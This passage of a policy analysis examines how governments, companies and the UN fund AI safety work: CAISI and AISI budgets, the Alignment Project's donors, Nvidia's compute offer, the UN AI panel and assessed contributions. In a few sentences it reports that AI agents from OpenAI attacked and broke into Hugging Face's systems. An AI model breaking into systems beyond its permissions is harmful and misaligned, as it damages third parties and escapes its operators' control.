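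The support was therefore broad, but committee members could praise a larger authorisation without having to take the money from anything else. Members of the appropriations committees do have to, because they divide a fixed total among many agencies. For scale, $100 million a year would be almost double the minimum that Congress set for all of NIST's AI work in 2026.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the full House had voted on H.R. 9363. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte hoped to pass a broader AI bill before then that would provide $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. His chances looked poor, since most Democrats had objected to how an earlier draft would override state AI laws. In November his Democratic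 co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking a related bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The unfinished 2027 budget

Kratsios spoke in favour of more money for CAISI, but the administration requested a smaller budget for NIST, the agency that houses it. NIST received $1,847 million for 2026, and the administration asked for $854 million for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

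Earmarks, which are projects chosen by individual members of Congress, account for part of this 54% cut. NIST's 2026 budget included $662 million for them, and the request included none. Excluding earmarks, the cut is about 28%. In April, a House subcommittee proposed $1.3 billion, including $275 million for earmarks (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding*). That would be a cut of about 14%, again excluding earmarks.

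These totals show little about the administration's plans for CAISI, which receives about half of 1% of NIST's budget. The administration could have meant to cut NIST without cutting CAISI. Its view may also have changed after the request became public. Kratsios spoke three months later, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Still, asking Congress for a specific amount would have been the clearest sign that the administration wanted more money for CAISI, and Kratsios did not name one.

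The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate sum for CAISI. The amount the senators want for the centre is unconfirmed. Congress put that detail in the explanatory statement for 2026, and the Senate committee has published one for 2027 too.

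Whatever the amount, it is only a proposal. The bill's cover page calls it a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which a committee debates and amends a bill. By mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws mostly continue the previous year's funding. If this one does so for CAISI, the centre can spend at a rate of up to $10 million a year, or about $2 million from the start of October to the expiry date. Stopgap laws also usually bar agencies from starting new programmes. The centre therefore has to plan its recruitment without knowing its budget for a year that has already started.

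### Britain's larger institute

Britain started with a bigger sum, the £100 million that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now AISI.

The institute's annual spending since then is harder to establish. Transformer put its funding in 2026 at almost six times CAISI's, which suggests a little under US$90 million if the comparison is with CAISI's US$15 million. *AI on a budget*, a report by Dudley-Nicholson for the Australian news agency AAP, gives AISI's annual budget as $120 million. It does not state the currency, but if the figure is in Australian dollars, as seems likely, it is worth roughly US$80 million. Together these figures suggest a budget of roughly £60 million to £70 million a year. Both are second-hand and describe budgets rather than spending. AISI's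 actual spending should be in the accounts of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

In October 2026 the Labour government promised AISI "an additional £120 million investment" as part of its Budget package, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not give a period for this money, although it does for some of the other funding. A new institute for the economics of AI, for instance, is to receive an extra £23 million "over the next three years".

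How much the £120 million would increase AISI's budget depends heavily on the period it covers, which is not stated. If AISI now has about £65 million a year, adding the full amount in a single year would almost triple its budget. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, or about 60%. Spread over ten years, it would add less than a fifth to the annual budget.

"Additional" is also ambiguous, because the Treasury did not publish what AISI would have received otherwise. If the institute's existing funding was due to fall, part of the £120 million may only replace the lost funding. Until the government publishes that baseline and a yearly schedule, nobody can calculate a delivery ratio for the £120 million or work out how much of it is new.

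### The computing projects that Labour shelved

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 and the following month shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of that, £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of powerful computers for researchers. The new government said its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it.

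These projects were not mainly about safety, although researchers outside the AI companies need such computers to study large models. What happened to them shows the risk of planning around money that has only been announced. The university and the researchers had been counting on funding that, according to Labour, had never been budgeted. Anyone who had checked whether the Treasury had allocated the money would have had some warning.

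In June 2025, after a delay of about ten months, the same Labour government restored part of the promise by announcing up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh. That is 94% of the £800 million for the original machine, but only 58% of the £1.3 billion. This too was a pledge, and if the university eventually receives the full amount, a record that starts in 2025 will show a promise kept, while one that starts in 2023 will show a delay and a smaller sum. AISI, which already had staff and work in progress, stayed open throughout.

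### Canada and Australia

Australia set up its AI Safety Institute later and with less money. The institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the financial year when a Senate committee examined it. At the hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, contrasted this with the British and Canadian budgets. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would grow stronger over time. Dudley-Nicholson gives the Canadian institute's budget as $50 million over five years, probably in Canadian dollars.

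| Institute | Sum | Stage | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | $10m a year; "up to" $10m in 2026 | Appropriated | Fiscal years 2024–2026 |
| United States (CAISI) | $20m a year | Proposed authorisation, approved by a House committee | Fiscal years 2027–2032 |
| Britain (AISI) | Extra £120m | Announced with the Budget | Not stated |
| Canada | $50m, probably Canadian | Budget, as reported in the press | Five years |
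| Australia | A$29.9m | Budget, as a Senate committee heard | Four years |

The table has no column for money spent because all of these sums are budgets, proposals or announcements. It also leaves out Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office for lack of confirmed figures. The ranking is also uncertain. Canada's average of $10 million a year looks the same as CAISI's, but it is worth only about US$7 million if it is in Canadian dollars. CAISI can also use NIST's buildings and administration, and other institutes may get similar help from their departments that doesn't appear in their budgets.

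### Do states pay for their own security?

One explanation for these differences is that governments fund institutes to protect themselves, and the benefit to other states is a by-product. The British announcement supports this, because the Treasury listed AISI's money under "AI Security", beside £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI's share of the £415 million total is 29%.

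The timing also fits. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government must have prepared the package before then, but security fears had been growing for months.

American lawmakers use similar arguments. The official purpose of H.R. 9363 is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. When Congress funded CAISI for 2026, it also told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Such work can help other countries if the results are public, but Congress paid for it with American interests in mind.

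This motive changes the result of the five-state example, where a state got back only $0.4 million for every $1 million it paid. Suppose the state instead spends $1 million on its own institute and gets a further $0.7 million in benefits it doesn't have to share, such as private advice on protecting its power grid. Its return is now $1.1 million, so it will pay even if nobody else does. The other four states still get $0.4 million each from the work it publishes.

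Self-interest can therefore produce shared goods without any pledge, but it will probably produce too few. The state will stop expanding its institute once another $1 million brings less than $1 million of benefit at home, even if it would bring the other four states a total of $1.6 million.

The United States doesn't fit this explanation well. It has the largest AI industry and a lot to protect, so it should be willing to pay more than Britain, yet CAISI has about a sixth of AISI's funding. One possible reason is that the United States may fund its security work through other agencies. Under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, developers would have to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, according to MeriTalk's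 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is 268 times CAISI's maximum for 2026, although most of CISA's work is unrelated to testing AI models. Intelligence agencies also have classified budgets, so outsiders can't calculate how much the United States spends in total on examining AI.

Britain has another reason to pay, because its institute gives it access to American models. Transformer also credits AISI with more influence inside its own government than CAISI has, including close work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Because AISI's budget buys Britain access and advice as well as published research, it is a weak guide to what Britain would pay into an international fund, which would bring fewer of these private benefits.

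On balance, the security explanation accounts better for why governments pay than for how much they pay. It fits the British package and the reasons American lawmakers give for their bills. But it can explain CAISI's small budget only by assuming large spending elsewhere, much of which nobody outside the government can observe.

### Do annual budgets and elections cut promises short?

The other explanation is that governments intend to keep their promises, but later budgets and elections undo them. This may well have happened to USAID's share of the Network's research pledge, and Labour's decision on the computing projects is a clear example.

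Funding for the institutes has been steadier. CAISI kept its $10 million from Joe Biden's presidency into Donald Trump's second term, despite a new name and new priorities. AISI began under Sunak, kept working under Keir Starmer, and has been promised more money under Andy Burnham. In both countries the institute already had employees and a place in a department's budget when a new leader took office. It could continue without any action from the new government, whereas the Edinburgh supercomputer needed ministers to find £800 million.

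Annual budgeting has kept CAISI's budget flat, which is not the effect the explanation predicts. Congress did not agree on a new spending bill for NIST for 2025 and passed a stopgap law for the whole year instead. It started 2027 with another stopgap. Such laws tend to keep funding at the previous year's level. Over the same three years, AI models became much more capable and the number worth testing grew, so a flat budget covered less of the work each year. This broke no promise, because Congress had not promised more money.

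Elections can also help an institute. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Lofgren has already backed the $100 million figure, though as an authorisation. Even if the new Congress passes a six-year authorisation, paying for it will take six separate appropriations, and voters will elect at least two more Congresses before the last appropriation.

An administration can also change what an institute does without changing its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, and the halt to publication followed two months later. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million throughout.

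Most of these risks are still ahead for Australia. If the A$3.5 million was for the first of the four years, the government left A$26.4 million, or 88% of the total, for the other three. That averages A$8.8 million a year, two and a half times the first-year amount. Australians elect a federal parliament about every three years, so a different government may have to fund the larger payments.

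## The Alignment Project, a shared research fund led by Britain

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that takes contributions from other governments, companies and foundations. It pays for alignment research at universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. It opened on 30 July 2025 with "over £15 million", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI had nine partners at launch. Two were Canadian (the country's AI safety institute and CIFAR) and two were British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The others were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The project offered grants of up to £1 million each, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from AWS,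 and venture capital for start-ups.

By 20 February 2026 the total had passed £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute had joined, along with the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and 60 won funding. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

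### Who put in the money

AISI lists its partners without saying how much each one gave. Only three of them have a public figure attached.

| Payer | Public figure | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m ($7.5m) | Grant |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5m | Cloud computing credits |
| Canada, through CIFAR | Up to C$1m (about £0.5m) | Grants to Canadian researchers |
| Britain (AISI, UKRI and ARIA) | None | Grants and staff time |
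| Australia | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | None | Computing from Anthropic; Microsoft's not stated |
| Foundations and investors | None | Grants and venture capital |

These three figures add up to about £11.1 million, almost all of it from the two companies. That is 41% of the £27 million. Nobody has said who is providing the other £16 million, though Britain is probably the largest contributor.

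Even this calculation assumes that the £27 million includes the AWS credits, and it may not. When CIFAR invited Canadians to apply in 2025, it described the credits as an addition to the £15 million-plus fund. If the credits are separate, OpenAI's grant is 21% of the total and almost £21 million has no named source.

The fund also has fewer funders than its list of partners suggests. The list names both CIFAR and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but the institute is giving its money through CIFAR, as BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported. It also names Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer OpenAI's grant and may not have added money of its own.

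Canada is the only state other than Britain with a known contribution, about 2% of £27 million. The Australian share is unknown. Ayres and Charlton announced a memorandum on joint research and information sharing between the two countries' institutes in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, but did not mention the fund. Even if Australia's institute had given its whole A$3.5 million budget for one year to the Alignment Project, which is very unlikely because it also has staff to pay, states other than Britain would still have contributed less than 9%.

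### One application form, several funders

The partners share an application process but do not seem to pool their money in one account. Researchers apply through a British government website. AISI's staff assess the short first application, then help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel reviews the full proposals, and a selection board makes the funding decisions.

Individual funders keep a good deal of control. Each may score proposals by its own criteria and set its own grant terms, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), also from the institute, states that a winning university signs its agreement with "the funder(s)" and that only some funders accept applications from for-profit companies. The recommended length is four to six months for projects that the institute pays for directly,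 compared with six to 24 months for the fund in general.

Canada contributed through CIFAR, which chose four projects, all in Canada, and gave each C$165,000 for one year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where two of the recipients work, describes the money as coming from CIFAR's own programme. The Canadian government therefore paid Canadian researchers through a Canadian organisation, and none of its money had to leave the country. It also got help from British reviewers and a place in an international coalition.

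This makes it easier for a government to join, because it can tell its taxpayers that the money will be spent at home. But the fund cannot move money to wherever the best proposals are. If the four strongest unfunded projects were in Kenya, Canada's contribution could not fund them.

It is also unclear what the partners have promised one another. OpenAI calls its contribution a grant and has an organisation to administer it, which suggests a written contract. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced only that it would take part in a coalition that "plans to direct up to $20 million", without giving its own share. The partners may well have agreements with one another, but none of these announcements mentions one. An outsider could not count most of the £27 million as committed under the UN trust fund office's definition, which requires a signed arrangement.

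### Awards, payments and the missing second round

The fund named 60 winners less than seven months after its launch, a much clearer result than anything in the public record of the Network's $11 million research pledge. Applicants had expected decisions in November 2025, so the announcement came about three months late, although some researchers may have signed their agreements earlier.

Official statements differ on the amount awarded. The government announced "over £27 million" in February. Two weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fund's web page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now gives "over £27 million" as the amount awarded in the first round. That would be an average of about £450,000 per project, five times what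 CIFAR gave each of its four projects.

Payment takes longer because researchers normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. Funders can stop paying or ask for a partial refund if a project fails. A team with £450,000 for 24 months that started in March 2026 would have received about £170,000, or 38% of its grant, by the end of November, with no payment overdue. Neither the fund's web page nor the minister's answer gives the total paid so far, so there is no delivery ratio for the fund.

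In February, AISI and the government both said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The fund's web page now says applications are closed and AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

AISI has not explained the change, but the figures suggest a lack of money. If the first round used the whole £27 million, the second was unfunded when the government announced it. Someone would have had to contribute more within months, and no partner had publicly promised to. The second round was also not strictly a pledge, because the government gave a season for it but no amount. The government did not say whether any of AISI's extra £120 million was for the Alignment Project.

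### Whether company money adds to public money

Contributions from companies, unlike those from states, can replace public money instead of adding to it. If a company gives £5 million and the government then spends £5 million less than it had planned, the fund is no larger than it would have been without the gift. The company gets the credit, but it has in effect paid part of the taxpayers' share.

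Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's money added to the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the grant as increasing the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that could receive funding in the round. OpenAI joined after applicants had submitted their proposals, and 41 of the 101 shortlisted projects still missed out, so there were enough projects to use the extra money. At the average award, OpenAI's £5.6 million covers about 12 projects.

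It is unclear what the British government would have done if OpenAI had not joined. Ministers might have found more money themselves, or they might have funded only 48 projects. Comparing Britain's contribution before and after February 2026 would help, but neither figure is public.

With OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic as partners, other governments may also see less need to contribute to the fund and be more tempted to free ride. The small contribution from states other than Britain is consistent with this, but it could equally be because Canada and Australia have small institutes of their own to run.

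### Whether companies can pay without steering the research

OpenAI says its funding does not influence how the fund selects projects. The timing partly supports this, since AISI had set its research priorities and received the applications months before OpenAI joined. But the fund's rules let any funder apply its own scoring, which would allow a company more influence than OpenAI says it has used.

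Funders can also influence projects after the award. The fund decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending on who is paying, and AISI told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. Start-ups that take venture capital give up equity, and their investors may want to keep valuable findings private.

Some people connected to the fund also have ties to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of the expert advisers who guide its research focus, is also on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep the public post. A letter from the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests public money in AI research. ARIA and Anthropic are both partners in the Alignment Project.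 None of this shows that anyone changed a funding decision, and the field has few senior experts without ties to a developer.

How much steering matters depends on the research. A company that paid for a safety test of its own model would have an interest in the result. Most of the projects that AISI and CIFAR describe in detail are further from any product. They include work by economists at Yale and MIT on the rules and incentives around AI systems, and a Stanford project on making model training more predictable. Some results could still be unwelcome to companies. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety mechanism or whether AI systems need more fundamental safeguards. Companies rely heavily on such training, so it is reassuring that CIFAR is paying for this project.

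OpenAI justifies its grant by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Its researchers have the most powerful models and ample computing power, but it says outsiders are often just as good at theoretical and exploratory work and may find approaches its staff would miss. Giving the money to AISI also puts a government body between the company and the researchers it funds, which protects their independence better than a direct grant would.

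It also seems fair for AI companies to pay for some of the research, since they create much of the risk and earn the profits. They can act quickly, too, because they don't need a vote in a legislature. But when contributions are voluntary, each company decides how much is fair. The technology news site DIGIT called the fund's £27 million "a rounding error" compared with the sums going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. The company's grant is less than a thousandth of 1% of that. A valuation isn't cash the company can spend, but a grant this small is little evidence of how much OpenAI would be willing to give. Under a compulsory levy, AI companies couldn't choose their own share or withdraw when they liked.

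### Nvidia's offer of computing

The largest company offer to British safety research is separate from the Alignment Project. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced a donation of computing "valued at $250 million over five years" for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider British research community, and some is for Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. Nvidia is offering no cash, although CNA's headline was *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*.

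Donors to British-led safety research probably gave up far less than £214 million, the sum of the Alignment Project's £27 million and Nvidia's $250 million. Nvidia's part is about £187 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, or 87% of the total.

Suppose a cloud company charges a list price of $4 for an hour on one chip and spends $1.50 to supply it. A donation of $50 million a year at list price then provides 12.5 million hours a year, which cost the company $18.75 million to supply, or about $94 million over five years. That is 38% of the headline value, and counting the donation at cost reduces the combined total from £214 million to about £97 million. The cost is lower still if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

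Falling prices could also reduce the donation's value. If Nvidia has promised the same number of hours each year and the price of an hour falls by 20% a year, hours worth $50 million in the first year will be worth about $20 million in the fifth, and the whole donation about $168 million. If it has promised $50 million worth at each year's prices, researchers will get more hours each year as prices fall. Nvidia's wording suggests the second, but on the day of the announcement wallstreet-online's *250 Millionen US-Dollar* reported that the technical and commercial details were still open.

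Nvidia plans to deliver the computing through British cloud companies that use its chips, but the choice of companies was also still open. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it and partners such as Nscale and CoreWeave would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with up to 120,000 of its chips (Nvidia, 2025). If Nvidia pays such partners for the donated hours, some of the money may return to it when they order more chips.

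The list price still matters because a university group with no bargaining power might have to pay it. Credits worth $1 million at list price could therefore save that group $1 million, even if they cost the donor much less. Academic researchers also badly lack computing. But a group that needs a postdoctoral researcher more than it needs chips will value the credits at less than their list price, because it can't use them to pay a salary. The cost of supplying the credits is the better figure for comparing what different donors have given up, but cloud companies rarely publish it. The number of computing hours researchers use is easier to check, and Nvidia should have a first year of figures to report by late 2027.

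## The UN's AI panel, the AI Safety Report and the proposed $3 billion fund

Summarising research on AI costs far less than doing it, so a joint assessment of AI's risks should be one of the easier projects for governments to fund together. There are two main assessments. Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, and its two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, published its preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions of the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

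Anyone can read these assessments for free. Dozens of governments support each project, but only one is known to have paid for the Safety Report, and only three appear among the UN panel's donors.

### The UN panel's donors

The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), deals with money in two paragraphs. One asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", so it adds nothing to the UN's budget. The other "encourages" states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, so no state promised any money by supporting the resolution.

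A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) had a similar clause on voluntary contributions. The final version adds that these contributions are to be "made public in the interest of full transparency".

The last page of the panel's preliminary report lists four donors of "financial and in-kind contributions": the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. According to the page, the panel could not have done its work without them. The Omidyar fund is part of the American philanthropic group that also promised $250,000 towards the AI institutes' research pledge. The page gives no amounts and does not separate cash from help in kind. Without amounts or earlier pledges to compare them with, outsiders cannot calculate what share of any promised support was delivered.

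Three of 193 governments contribute directly, but other states contribute indirectly through the UN offices and agencies they help to fund. Most of the 21 people the report lists in the panel's secretariat come from these bodies. Two of the 21 work on "Fundraising & Logistics", and three help with editing and drafting.

Support for the panel is also less universal than the resolution suggests. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A government that voted against the panel is not free riding if it declines to fund it. The 114 governments that voted in favour but are not on the donor list are harder to excuse, although some are very poor and others may have given since July.

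The current donors have not publicly promised to continue giving. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review in its 2027–28 session.

### Who pays for the AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the AI Safety Report, and the UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Finlay (2026) calls the report "UK-funded" in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.

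British procurement notices show much of the cost of the AI Safety Report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, gave a £200,000 contract for the first edition and an interim version to Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded (DSIT, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). For the second edition, DSIT announced a £720,000 contract for Mila to find and pay the writers, designers and proofreaders from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026 (DSIT, *International Resource*, Find Tender, 2025). DSIT also agreed to pay a translation company £62,820 (DSIT, 2025).

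The three contracts have a combined value of £982,820, but the notices do not record payments. A contract creates a legal debt once the supplier has done the work, and both editions came out, so Britain has very probably paid most or all of the money. This is much better evidence than exists for the AI institutes' $11 million research pledge.

The contracts leave out the British government's own staff. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine people from AISI and five from Mila in the secretariat. If each of the nine AISI staff spent half a year on the report, at £80,000 a year, they would add £360,000 to the cost.

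The other governments mainly provide advice. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of an expert advisory panel. The list includes China but not the United States. The panel "provided technical feedback only". The UK government's earlier list of members, *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, includes the chief executive of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Such employers presumably pay for their experts' time.

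If the nominees of the 28 countries other than Britain each spent five days on the drafts, at £800 a day, their time would be worth £112,000, about a seventh of the £782,820 total for Britain's contracts for the second edition. Some governments may have given more, since the report's disclaimer refers to "the governments that have supported its development" without explaining how.

Britain therefore resembles Olson's privileged group, as it does in the AI institutes' network. The cost is also small, since the £720,000 contract is around 1% of AISI's estimated annual budget. In return, Britain got to start the world's best-known review of AI risks and appoint its chair.

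No other government has to take over if Britain stops funding the report. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, found no renewal of Bengio's term as chair after 31 March 2026, when the Mila contract also ended. Britain may still fund a third edition, but it would need to sign a new contract or extend the old one.

### The dispute over donors' influence

A week after the UN panel's report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it for giving no funding amounts or conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They called these omissions a reason for more transparency and said they were "not evidence of capture".

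The amounts matter because they indicate how much power a donor has over the panel. If the panel costs $5 million a year, it can easily manage without a government that gives $50,000. A government that gives $2.5 million could cripple the panel by leaving, and the panel's members would know that. Germany, Japan and Spain could each be in either position. Under the resolution, contributions are to be made public. A list of donors' names arguably complies, but it leaves out the amounts.

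Tucker and colleagues recommended publishing the amounts and conditions, and ring-fencing or pooling contributions so that no government's money would correspond to a particular piece of work. Pooling would make it harder for a large donor to pay only for the topics it liked, though the donor could still threaten to leave.

They also recommended separating the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. Some governments had the same concern during the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that member states were unwilling to give that office the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. Oweke also describes UN bodies competing over mandates as donor contributions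 shrink. An office in that position has a reason to keep donors happy, even if they don't ask for anything.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

The UN could acknowledge conflicts of interest without accepting that they had affected any finding. The resolution requires panel members to disclose their conflicts, so it assumes that some will have them. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including that members would step aside from some matters. A conflict involving a donor would be harder to manage, because a donor can't step aside from one chapter of a report that its money helped to produce.

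The United Nations' *FAQ*, written before the dispute, states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. These rules protect the panel from UN officials but don't address what happens if a donor dislikes a report and stops paying.

The panel's first thematic brief covered the incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem. They again complained about the panel's "structural opacity".

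This is weak evidence of donor influence. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", and Bengio was warning about loss of control over AI long before the panel existed. Three of the four named donors are governments rather than companies or investors.

As far as the public record shows, the AI Safety Report depends more on its funder than the UN panel does on any one government. British ministers appointed the chair, British officials help to run the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the writers had full discretion over the content. DSIT awarded the £720,000 contract to Mila without competition and prepared an assessment of possible conflicts of interest, which is not public. Kahl reports that when a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied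 that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

### Charging every member instead

The UN could rely less on donors by charging every member a share of the panel's cost. It already funds its regular budget this way, through assessed contributions that members owe under the UN Charter.

The UN's formula starts with each country's share of world income, averaged over several years, and reduces it for countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per person. No country's share is above 22% or below 0.001%, and the poorest countries pay no more than 0.01%. The General Assembly resets the shares every three years.

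Suppose the panel costs $5 million a year and the UN divides the whole amount using the shares for 2025 to 2027.

| Member state | Share | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $1.1 million |
| China | 20% | $1 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $350,000 |
| Germany | 5.7% | $280,000 |
| Spain | 1.9% | $95,000 |
| A state on the minimum | 0.001% | $50 |

Germany, Japan and Spain would together owe about $725,000, or 14.5% of the total. Other states would pay the rest, and even the smallest could afford its $50 share. Nearly all governments could end up paying for the panel, up from under 2%.

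UN members do not always pay what they owe. In a January 2026 letter, Secretary-General António Guterres warned them that unpaid dues to the regular budget had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. The United States owed most of it. Members' payments during 2025 came to about 77% of that year's bills.

The main penalty is in Article 19 of the Charter. A state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed what it was billed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that circumstances beyond its control kept it from paying. A state billed $100 million a year therefore keeps its vote until it owes $200 million. It can owe $190 million indefinitely and still vote, as long as it pays each new bill.

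The penalty also matters less to some states than to others. Most Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and Article 19 does not affect voting in the Security Council, so a permanent member would keep its veto. A small country may value its Assembly vote highly, since it has few other ways to influence the UN. The penalty would persuade the United States to pay only if it valued its Assembly vote more than the hundreds of millions of dollars a year it would have to pay.

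The shortage came up in February 2026, when Guterres introduced the list of proposed panel members. A reporter quoted the phrase "within existing resources" and asked how a system with no money could support the panel, since the UN expected to run out of cash in July. According to the UN transcript, Guterres said he was sure there would be many ways to fund it and that members would pay their dues. Asked why the United States would pay, he said only that "obligations are obligations".

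Guterres also wanted members to change a financial rule that was worsening the shortage. The UN had to return any unspent part of its budget to members, even when it was unspent only because other members had never paid their dues. If the UN budgeted $100 million, received $80 million and spent $80 million, it could owe members $20 million that it did not have. At the launch of the panel's report on 1 July, Guterres said that the UN would, on a trial basis, return unspent funds only when it had the cash, according to a UN transcript.

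Assessed funding would spread the AI panel's costs across far more governments, but it would also make the panel's budget depend heavily on the United States, which opposed the appointment of its members and owes the UN more than any other member. Voluntary funding avoids that problem but depends on a few willing donors. Soon after the resolution, Mishra and Manger (2025) warned in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the panel would need predictable money while the UN's budget was under pressure. Because the panel uses both regular UN staff and donations, a shortage of either could disrupt its work.

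Even so, a delivery ratio of 0.77 is respectable for a very bad year, since members still paid more than $2.5 billion. Legal shares work better in some other organisations, including the physics laboratory CERN, where a treaty sets out members' duty to pay.

### The Global Fund for AI

Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI at the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The fund would be far larger than either assessment, but it is mostly not for safety. It would help developing countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Anews.

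A UN advisory body had already proposed a global AI fund in 2024. Later that year, member states asked Guterres for ways to finance training and infrastructure through voluntary contributions, and his office published a report on the options in 2025.

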